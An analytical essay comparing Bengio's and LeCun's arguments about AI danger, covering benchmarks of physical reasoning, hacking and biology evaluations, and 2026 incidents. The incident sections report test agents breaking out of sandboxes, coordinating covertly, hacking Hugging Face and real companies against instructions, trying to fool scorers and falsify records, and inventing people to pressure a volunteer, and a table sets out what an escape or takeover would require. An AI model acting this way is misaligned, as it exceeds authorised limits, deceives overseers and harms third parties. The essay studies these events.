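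People also remember the story because the chain reaction worked, and physicists have surely said "Nuts!" to plenty of ideas that deserved it. This does not undermine Rabi's reply, since he took the 10 per cent as given and said only that it was too high to ignore. The same would not be true of a much smaller probability. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online commentary on the episode, a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking about at all.

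### Is this Pascal's wager?

Some critics say Bengio's reasoning would justify precautions against any catastrophe, however improbable. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should live as if God exists because they risk an infinite loss if they live otherwise and are wrong. An infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite at any probability above zero, so evidence about the danger's likelihood no longer matters.

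Bengio replies that the probability is not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5 per cent. Nor does anyone have to treat the loss as infinite, since many possible catastrophes short of extinction would be bad enough to justify precaution. The usual methods for making decisions therefore apply.

This answers the comparison with Pascal, but it doesn't yet justify any particular law. The 5 per cent figure is an opinion, and Bengio himself says that such polls can't drive policy alone. It also covers the whole risk, while a legislator needs to know how much of that risk a law would remove. Suppose a law cut the risk from 5 to 4.9 per cent. That is a reduction of one chance in a thousand, which is far larger than Pascal's vanishing probabilities and, with eight billion lives at stake, would prevent eight million deaths in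 expectation. But nobody has measured such a reduction, and an ill-judged law could just as well raise the risk.

### How good was the evidence that changed his mind?

The best defence of Bengio's alarm at ChatGPT is that he had said years earlier what would count as progress. In his 2016 interview, he told Knight that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would, and that this was still far off. He also named learning without human labels as a big unsolved problem. ChatGPT could do the first much of the time, and language models learn mostly from text that nobody has labelled. So although fluent conversation is not obviously a dangerous capability, he was not merely impressed by ChatGPT's fluency.

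Even so, this was evidence about the pace of AI, and the size of his revision is hard to justify. He wrote in June 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. Suppose each range held 90 per cent of his probability, with the rest split evenly on either side. His chance of superhuman AI within 20 years then rose from 5 to 95 per cent, or from odds of 1 to 19 to 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, that shift requires evidence 361 times more likely if such AI was less than 20 years away than if it was further off. Two chatbots and a promising research project are hardly that strong as evidence. He was probably too confident before the revision, after it, or both. Evidence only 19 times more likely would have moved him to even odds, which would have supported his argument about slow lawmaking almost as well.

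Language models also surprised LeCun, but he attributes their success to the nature of text, so he thinks it reveals little about progress elsewhere. In mathematics and software, at least, the gap in reasoning has since closed much faster than Bengio expected before 2023. Robots still lag behind, but Bengio defines human-level AI only by cognitive tasks, so this lag doesn't count against his forecast.

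### Motives on both sides

In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio says that before ChatGPT he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. This makes his change of mind a weaker argument against LeCun. If Bengio held his old view partly because it was convenient, the fact that he gave it up doesn't refute someone who holds it for better reasons, and LeCun's doubts about prediction and planning have to be judged on their merits.

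Bengio now has motives as well. He is known around the world for his warnings, and Canada and Germany have just committed more than 200 million dollars to LawZero's work on safe AI. In 2023 he conceded that biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and asked people on both sides, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty. In January 2026 he told Fortune that new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" about a technical solution (Goldman, 2026). A suspicious reader can discount that too, because the research was his own. Such suspicion is a good reason to check his arguments, but it can't replace checking them.

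### Does the case depend on short timelines?

Bengio says his concern does not rest on the assumption that bigger models and better engineering will be enough. His FAQ offers a way to see what it does rest on. He asks readers to put a probability on each of four statements, assuming no relevant new regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
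- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With invented values of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.8 for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7 per cent. Lowering A to 0.1 still gives a risk of 1.4 per cent. So someone can accept the case without believing that superhuman AI is near, as long as they don't put the chance of its early arrival close to zero.

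Confidence in society's defences can affect the risk more than the timeline does. If D rises from 0.8 to 0.99 while A stays at 0.5, the risk drops to 0.35 per cent. LeCun hopes that AI will help defenders of computer networks more than attackers. If the same were true of other dangers, it would support his position more than his doubts about how soon machines will match people.

Whether a timeline is short also depends on how long preparation takes. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell describes a hard-to-notice threshold after which people will lose control of AI sooner than they can learn how to keep it. If the research takes 50 years, a machine that is 40 years away is already too close, even before counting the time needed to make laws.

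### From uncertain to imminent

Bengio stated the danger much more strongly in the autumn of 2026. In September, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Later that month, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described the dangers as "real and imminent", though he added that the future remained uncertain and debated. In 2023 he had asked governments to act before the evidence was available, but now he made a claim they could check, that some of it already existed.

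Bengio asked the Council to agree that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, and that frontier AI should need a licence, as medicines and aircraft do. He says nobody yet has a method for controlling the most capable systems, so his condition would in effect ban them until somebody finds one. He had gone nearly as far in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a ban on powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe".

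His October letter is stricter still: "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this would rule out any technology with the slightest chance of disaster. It would also revive the comparison with Pascal, because his earlier answer, that 5 per cent is not tiny, doesn't justify refusing tiny risks. Legislators would be better guided by his 2024 statement that any rational decision must weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers.

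In the same letter, he doubts that governments will regulate sufficiently in time, even with the companies asking them to. He had long argued for starting early because lawmaking is slow. Two weeks after asking the Security Council for licences, he gave the same reason when urging researchers to leave the frontier companies without waiting for a law.

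## Can a system be dangerous if it understands the physical world less well than a cat?

LeCun's inference from "less capable than a cat" to "not dangerous" would be sound if abilities always came in the same order. People do acquire them in roughly the same order, so anyone who can break into a bank's computers learned years earlier that a ball rolling behind a sofa still exists. If machines had to follow that order too, one that understood the physical world less well than a cat could not yet be a competent hacker.

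Machines have not gained abilities in the order that animals did. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already play draughts at an adult level but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. The observation that tasks easy for animals can be hard for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve seeing and moving, so both feel effortless even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved so recently that people still find it hard, even though some of it takes very little computation.

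LeCun accepts much of this. In his conversation with Manyika, he recalls that science fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov imagined testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, which computers now do routinely. He also notes that people once made careers of filling in tables of logarithms. He uses these examples to argue that human intelligence is specialised. But cats are specialised too, so a machine that falls short of a cat's intelligence may still be very good at tasks that cats don't need to do.

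"Animal level" also combines several abilities. LeCun lists a model of the physical world, memory, reasoning and planning, and a machine can have some of these without the others. A chess program, for example, plans many moves ahead but has no model of how a dropped chess piece falls.

### Tests borrowed from animals and infants

None of the tests below includes a cat, so the comparison has to rely on rodents, infants and children.

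Animal-AI is a simulated 3D arena in which researchers recreate laboratory experiments on animals. The player steers an agent towards rewards, which may be behind a wall or out of reach without a tool. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three leading models on 40 tasks that 59 children aged 6 to 10 had already tried. The children did better at every level of difficulty, and the models passed almost none of the hardest tasks.

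Part of the gap came from the controls. A model had to write short scripts such as "turn 180 degrees, go forward 10", and it saw a new picture only when a script had finished, so it could turn past a reward without seeing it. It could also use at most 30 scripts per task, whereas the children steered continuously and could learn from one task to the next. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

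*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) removes most of the demands on vision and movement by turning nine classic rodent experiments into grids of text characters. The model isn't told the goal and must work it out from rewards and penalties. One maze has food in four of its eight arms and tests memory of which arms have already been visited. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with about 70 per cent of the time for rodents. Averaged over all nine experiments, it scored 86.7 per cent, compared with 78.9 for rodents and 38 for random moves. But most of the leading models did badly at learning to avoid a shock that follows a warning signal, succeeding 10 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 for rats.

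This is weaker evidence that the models outperform rodents than it looks. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves instead of testing animals on the same tasks. The models' scores also use the best of three ways of drawing each maze. With only the standard view, they fall by roughly 5 to 15 points, which could eliminate Claude's lead. It is safer to conclude that last spring's best models were about as good as rodents at short-term memory and learning from rewards when someone had first reduced the physical world to text.

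Other tests borrow from research on infants. Psychologists can't ask a baby whether one solid object can pass through another, so they show it possible and impossible events and time how long it looks at each. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes how researchers adapted this method to AI. They measure how far a video model's predictions are from what happens next, and treat a larger error as greater surprise.

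*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell physically possible events from impossible ones in 1,416 computer-generated videos, such as a ball bouncing off a brick or passing through it. Each scene has two possible and two impossible versions, and an ending that is possible in one setting is impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by learning which endings look odd. People were right 96 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot model that can watch video, scored 56 per cent, when random guessing would score about 50. V-JEPA 2, a video model based on LeCun's own approach, scored 58 per cent, although an earlier V-JEPA had reached 98 per cent on an older test with simpler scenes. So in 2025, LeCun's alternative to language models had not yet overcome this weakness either.

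Even a pass on such a test can mislead. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether a model's prediction error rises at the place and time of the impossible event. They trained a V-JEPA model on video from cameras worn by babies and toddlers. Early in training, the error over the whole video and the error at the event gave opposite results on 43 of 150 video pairs. By the end of training they disagreed on only about 11 per cent, but the early result shows that a model can get the right answer because of something irrelevant elsewhere in the picture.

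### What newer models still get wrong

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles of a kind young children can solve, such as matching an object to its shadow. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent. Adults scored 94.1 per cent, and six-year-olds in a pilot study were about 20 points ahead of the model. On puzzles that involved following a line through a tangle, adults were right 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 13 per cent. The same models do well on university-level questions, and Chen and colleagues call this combination an "inverted profile of competence".

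By November two newer models had reached 78 to 81 per cent on these puzzles with tools for resizing the picture and zooming in on parts of it, but scored only 47 to 55 per cent without the tools, according to the AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026). The team also found that some of the weakness lies in using visual information rather than perceiving it. They showed a model rows of 6 to 20 objects. A simple program that read the model's internal encoding of the picture got every count right, but the model itself always answered wrongly when the objects were packed closely together.

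In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, correctly judged how objects were arranged in three dimensions about 86 per cent of the time from a picture. It was correct 95.5 to 99 per cent of the time when given the objects' ground coordinates as text instead of a picture.

Exact coordinates help much less when the model has to predict what will happen next. For *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) drew chain reactions of balls, ramps, dominoes and seesaws and asked models which people in the picture would die. The pictures come in pairs that differ in one small detail. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket at one end of a spiked seesaw. The ball outweighs a counterweight 1.25 squares wide, so the spikes hit a person below, but with a counterweight 1.5 squares wide the seesaw doesn't tip. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong.

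On 854 pictures, the two most accurate models, both from OpenAI, were right 75 per cent of the time about the person whose fate depended on the detail. They got both pictures completely right in about 40 per cent of pairs. Always giving the same answer to both pictures would score 50 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second. Giving three Claude models the exact positions as text improved their accuracy by at most 6 points. When Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation and the numbers it needed, the leading models reached 80 to 92 per cent. They mostly lacked the ability to work out which quantity mattered and estimate it.

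Ferrara didn't test any people, and deliberately chose cases close to a tipping point. Many adults would also fail to notice a quarter of a square, and a cat certainly would, so the result can't show whether AI understands the physical world better or worse than an animal. More worryingly, the models were overconfident. When four Claude models predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence whether that person would live or die, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

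Robots' abilities are similarly uneven. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots still struggle in unstructured environments, but self-driving cars are now used on a mass scale and have promising early safety records. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, and companies have spent many years working on driving. A machine can therefore become competent at one demanding physical task while remaining unable to do others, such as tidying a kitchen.

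### The Riemann hypothesis and the seesaw

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how far ahead the same family of models can be in symbolic work. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, every point where it equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, a standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula is off by at most about 550 at that point, and a similar limit holds for every larger number.

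Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but he said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

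Ferrara's seesaw problem, by contrast, takes a few lines of school physics. Claude models could help with the proof and fail at the seesaw in the same month, which is very hard to reconcile with a single scale of ability on which cats rank below mathematicians.

However, the two tasks had unequal conditions. Claude had an expert to guide it and a checker that rejected every false step. The models in DominoBench had one attempt at each question and no tools. They might have done much better if they could have written and run a small simulation, though Ferrara didn't try this. A hacker would let a model use tools, so tests without them can underestimate what it could help a hacker do.

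### Which harms need a cat's abilities?

Proving a theorem harms nobody, but the cat comparison is reassuring only if dangerous work is more like crossing a cluttered room than like proving theorems.

Hacking is much closer to theorem proving, because an attempt clearly works or fails. An intruder has to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and move from one computer to the next. This takes planning and memory, which a model can support by keeping notes in a file, but hardly any prediction of physical events. NotPetya, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, without understanding anything. LeCun could fairly reply that the people who wrote it supplied the intelligence, but human attackers can also supply whatever an AI model lacks.

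Attacking a power station can require physical understanding, such as how a turbine will respond to a command. Engineers have put much of that knowledge into manuals and equations, which models handle well. Cutting off the electricity also takes less understanding than wrecking the turbine.

A poor understanding of the physical world only partly limits the help a model could give someone making a biological weapon. The person already has eyes and hands, so the model only has to contribute knowledge, such as which procedure to follow and why the last attempt failed. But some laboratory skills are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether a culture is healthy. A model that misreads a photograph may give bad advice, so poor vision offers some protection, though less if the person could measure things and type in the results. Poor physical understanding would be a much bigger obstacle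 if an AI had to make the weapon without a human accomplice.

Loss of control covers events that require very different abilities. An agent that escapes a test environment and copies itself to other computers needs roughly the skills of a hacker and enough planning to avoid discovery. To stay out of human control for years, it also has to keep its computers running.

| Harm | Prediction of physical events | Planning and memory | Who does the physical work |
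|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Hardly any | Some | Usually nobody |
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | Some, for practical advice | Some | The person |
| An agent escaping to other computers | Hardly any | Some, more if it must hide | The people who already maintain those computers |
| A lasting takeover | A great deal | A great deal | Robots or human helpers |

The cat comparison is therefore a reason to worry less about a lasting takeover and slightly less about biological weapons, but almost no reason to worry less about hacking. A legislature could accept everything LeCun says about physical understanding and still require companies to test their models for hacking ability.

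Every harm in the table also needs some planning. A test of how well a model predicts how a ball will fall can't show how well it plans a series of steps inside a computer network, so that planning needs separate tests.

In his 2024 reply to sceptics, Bengio argues that an AI could become extremely dangerous without matching people at everything. It would only need to match the best people at AI research, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it without a break. Those copies might go on to solve the remaining problems, including those in robotics, so the AI could start out without a cat's understanding of the physical world. This is a serious possibility because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, where models are strongest. It would still take time, since somebody has to build the robots and test them on real floors and stairs.

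### How much safety does physical weakness buy?

LeCun's best reply is that the worst outcomes do require a good understanding of the physical world. Replacing worn-out chips, for example, takes factories, thousands of skilled workers and suppliers in many countries. An AI that can't do this work, or direct machines that can, depends on people at every stage. They may notice what it is doing and refuse to help, and if it killed them, it would soon stop running.

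Even a low error rate would compound, too. Suppose an AI in charge of a power station makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake shuts the station down. Its chance of getting through 100 decisions without a shutdown is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy, the chance is 0.6 per cent. Claude could discard a failed step in a proof and try again, but no one can undo a mistake that burns out a generator.

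Bengio's argument partly supports this reply. When he explains why an AI might want to get rid of humanity altogether, he assumes it can control robots and so no longer needs people. The two men could agree that this particular disaster requires capable robots and disagree only about how soon robots will be good enough.

An AI could use people instead of robots for physical work. A gang leader in prison can run a business outside by telephone, and an AI with access to money could hire people who don't know whom they are working for. It would be hard to run a chip industry this way, but much easier to get somebody to rent a warehouse or post a parcel.

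An AI could also cause a catastrophe that it doesn't survive. If an accomplice released an engineered virus, the virus would keep spreading even after every data centre lost power. LeCun's reply gives us reason to doubt that machines would rule permanently, but much less reason to doubt that they could cause millions of deaths.

The reply also assumes that an AI that depends on people will avoid harming them. But dependence would deter it only if it could foresee that harming people would cut off its electricity, and LeCun himself doubts that present systems have such foresight.

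## Have dangerous capabilities now been demonstrated?

Of the harms people fear from AI, hacking depends least on understanding the physical world, and there is now a good deal of public evidence about it. Since early 2025 companies and governments have published test results, accounts of criminal use and reports on their own accidents. Whether all this demonstrates a dangerous capability depends on what "demonstrated" means. It can mean any of the following:

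1. A test shows that a model has the ability.
2. Someone tries to use a model to do harm.
3. An incident occurs, but without grave harm.
4. Grave harm occurs.

A good enough test would prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but actual tests leave out real-world conditions, such as security staff who would notice an intruder. Sceptics can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence. If they accept only grave harm as proof, however, the proof will come only after the harm that regulation was meant to prevent.

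### Hacking tests

The British government's AI Security Institute gives models "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026, completes them 73 per cent of the time.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many computers and can take human experts weeks. The institute therefore built simulated networks. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and takes seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling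 Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are enough to show that the ability exists but too few to rank the two companies' models, since 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated networks were small, and the models started with access to them. AISI notes that the networks also had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests show that a model can take over a poorly defended network once it has been given access, but they come nowhere near showing that it could bring down a bank.

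Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is a fair criticism of the claim that Mythos was unique, but it should not reassure legislators, because it means two companies had the ability instead of one.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed, and depends heavily on whether the test takes place on paper or in a laboratory. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists, answering questions in their own specialities with access to the internet, scored 22 per cent on average, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. In the same year, Anthropic asked small groups of people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.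 According to the company's report on Claude Opus 4, those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether help from language models carries over to laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet for a set of tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without. The group with models did somewhat better at most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

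The result fits the suspicion that some laboratory skills are hard to put into words. But the test used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier, and it studied only novices, while people with more training might also seek a weapon. In biology, tests have shown more convincingly that models have dangerous knowledge than that amateurs can use it.

### Safeguards applied in doubt

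AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model crosses a stated threshold. Anthropic's threshold for weapons is roughly the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 the company applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, saying it had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

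The companies made these decisions as a precaution because their tests could no longer establish that the models were safe. The decisions were not admissions that the models were dangerous.

The companies have since taken similar steps over hacking. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 companies. The Decoder reports that critics compared this to 2019, when OpenAI judged its much weaker GPT-2 too dangerous to release. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its forthcoming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". "Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's scale.

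A company might exaggerate the power of its product, and Bengio acknowledged to the UN Security Council that many people suspect a marketing stunt. LeCun, however, told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Either way, outsiders' measurements deserve more weight than a company's choice of safeguards, and such measurements exist for hacking.

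### New attacks on encryption

AI has also produced original research on breaking codes. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data from quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break many older encryption methods. An internal Claude model found the results, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

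The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. For example, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps would need 2^100 steps for n = 1,024, which is far fewer than the exponential's 2^1,024 but still impractical.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards built on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

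The encryption is still secure, and nobody has used the attack. But the papers refute LeCun's old argument that a model trained on public data can't invent anything dangerous. Anthropic published what its model found, and three of the four papers help defenders, but a government or criminal group with a similar model could keep an attack secret.

### Attempts at misuse

Criminals and spies have already tried to use models for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for the main decisions. Claude also overstated its successes and sometimes made up login details, which slowed the attackers down.

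Because this attack had real victims, it is stronger evidence of danger than a test on a simulated network. But skilled people chose the targets and supervised, which makes it weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. The incidents of 2026, which nobody intended, are better evidence of that.

### How OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It ran the agents without many of the safeguards it applies to public products, to measure their full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

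Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. The test's makers acknowledge that many tasks in the set are probably impossible by the permitted route. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for other agents in a shared software service, and then found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Most hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer did not check this, so hacking another company gained them no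 points.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that they reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to any software it shipped. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

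UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face closed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected systems. OpenAI locked away the internal model that had done most of the damage and paused part of the training of models it meant to release. It is building more isolated sandboxes and now requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning that capable models write out as they work. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

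OpenAI had already seen plenty of warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but those on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service until it stopped working. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and a new message board appeared in its systems the next day.

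### Anthropic's cases and a British one

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

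In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to gain further access. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

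Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It informed the organisations it could reach and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on the firms it hires. But its search missed a January case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also reached real systems, Rigsby reports in *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*. According to SecurityWeek, that model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so.

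Late in July the British institute had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no harm from the actions, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

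Meta has also disclosed a similar incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 such incidents, including faked results as well as break-ins.

The harm in the cases described here consists of stolen data and credentials, repair work and considerable alarm. That is far less than the $10 billion of damage NotPetya caused, let alone mass death. Bengio has written that chatbots that flatter their users have sometimes had tragic effects, but those harms to individuals don't show that a model can cause a catastrophe.

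Unlike AISI's simulations, the attack on Hugging Face targeted a real company with its own security. It is therefore stronger evidence of dangerous capabilities than a high test score, even though the damage was limited. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that governments should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading the investigators' findings, he wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that the moment to act had come sooner than he had imagined.

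### Did the agents do what they were asked?

LeCun says the AI systems in these incidents followed their instructions, and he blames sandboxes that failed to contain them. Bengio told the UN Security Council that the systems had acted "against instructions". The incidents differ enough that each man could be right about some of them.

| Incident | Instructions | Barrier to the internet |
|---|---|---|
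| OpenAI | Use one specified weakness and no other route | A sandbox, which the agents broke through |
| Anthropic | Find the hidden data; this is a simulation with no internet access | None, by mistake |
| AISI | Solve the challenge; nothing said about deceiving people | None, on purpose |

In OpenAI's case, Bengio is right. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had been told to exploit only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back on ethical grounds, but none tried to alert a human.

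The investigators had only six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. But the instructions and quotations don't depend on the model's judgement, and they are enough to refute the literal version of LeCun's claim.

LeCun could mean that the agents did what their training had rewarded, and there is good evidence for that. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that fed into the model, and that the training then reinforced them. Bengio similarly argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that trial-and-error training leaves a system acting as though it could still earn the same rewards. He and LeCun hardly disagree on this point.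 But if training can override a plain instruction, a developer can't make an agent safe just by telling it what not to do.

Anthropic's cases fit LeCun's description better. The company had asked Claude to break into a system without limiting where it could look, so it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, and its own evidence complicates it. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and carried on each time. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

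AISI's case fits neither account well. The institute had opened the connection itself, so no sandbox leaked. The agents invented people and lied to a volunteer, but they did not disobey an order, because nobody had thought to forbid this.

Bengio also told the Council that the agents had attempted to evade detection. Many of OpenAI's agents did look for ways to falsify the record of their actions. But Greenblatt (2026) notes that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The British case better supports Bengio's claim, since that agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

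### Were the incidents preventable?

LeCun's other claim, that the incidents were "totally preventable", is well supported for these incidents. Closing a connection would have stopped Anthropic's incident, and OpenAI could have acted on any of several warnings. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026), written for a security company, likewise describes the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about a new kind of attacker.

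OpenAI ran the tests behind its figures afterwards, when it knew what to look for and had improved its monitors accordingly. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards. A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would have remained. Those seven would have had far fewer agents to work with, but a single agent found the working Hugging Face logins.

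LeCun's "totally preventable" is also a forecast about stronger agents, which the reports support less well. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Bengio's hypothesis is that the misbehaviour will become more severe unless developers change how they train models. In Anthropic's first three cases, the newest model was the only one to stop of its own accord, which counts against his hypothesis, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases.

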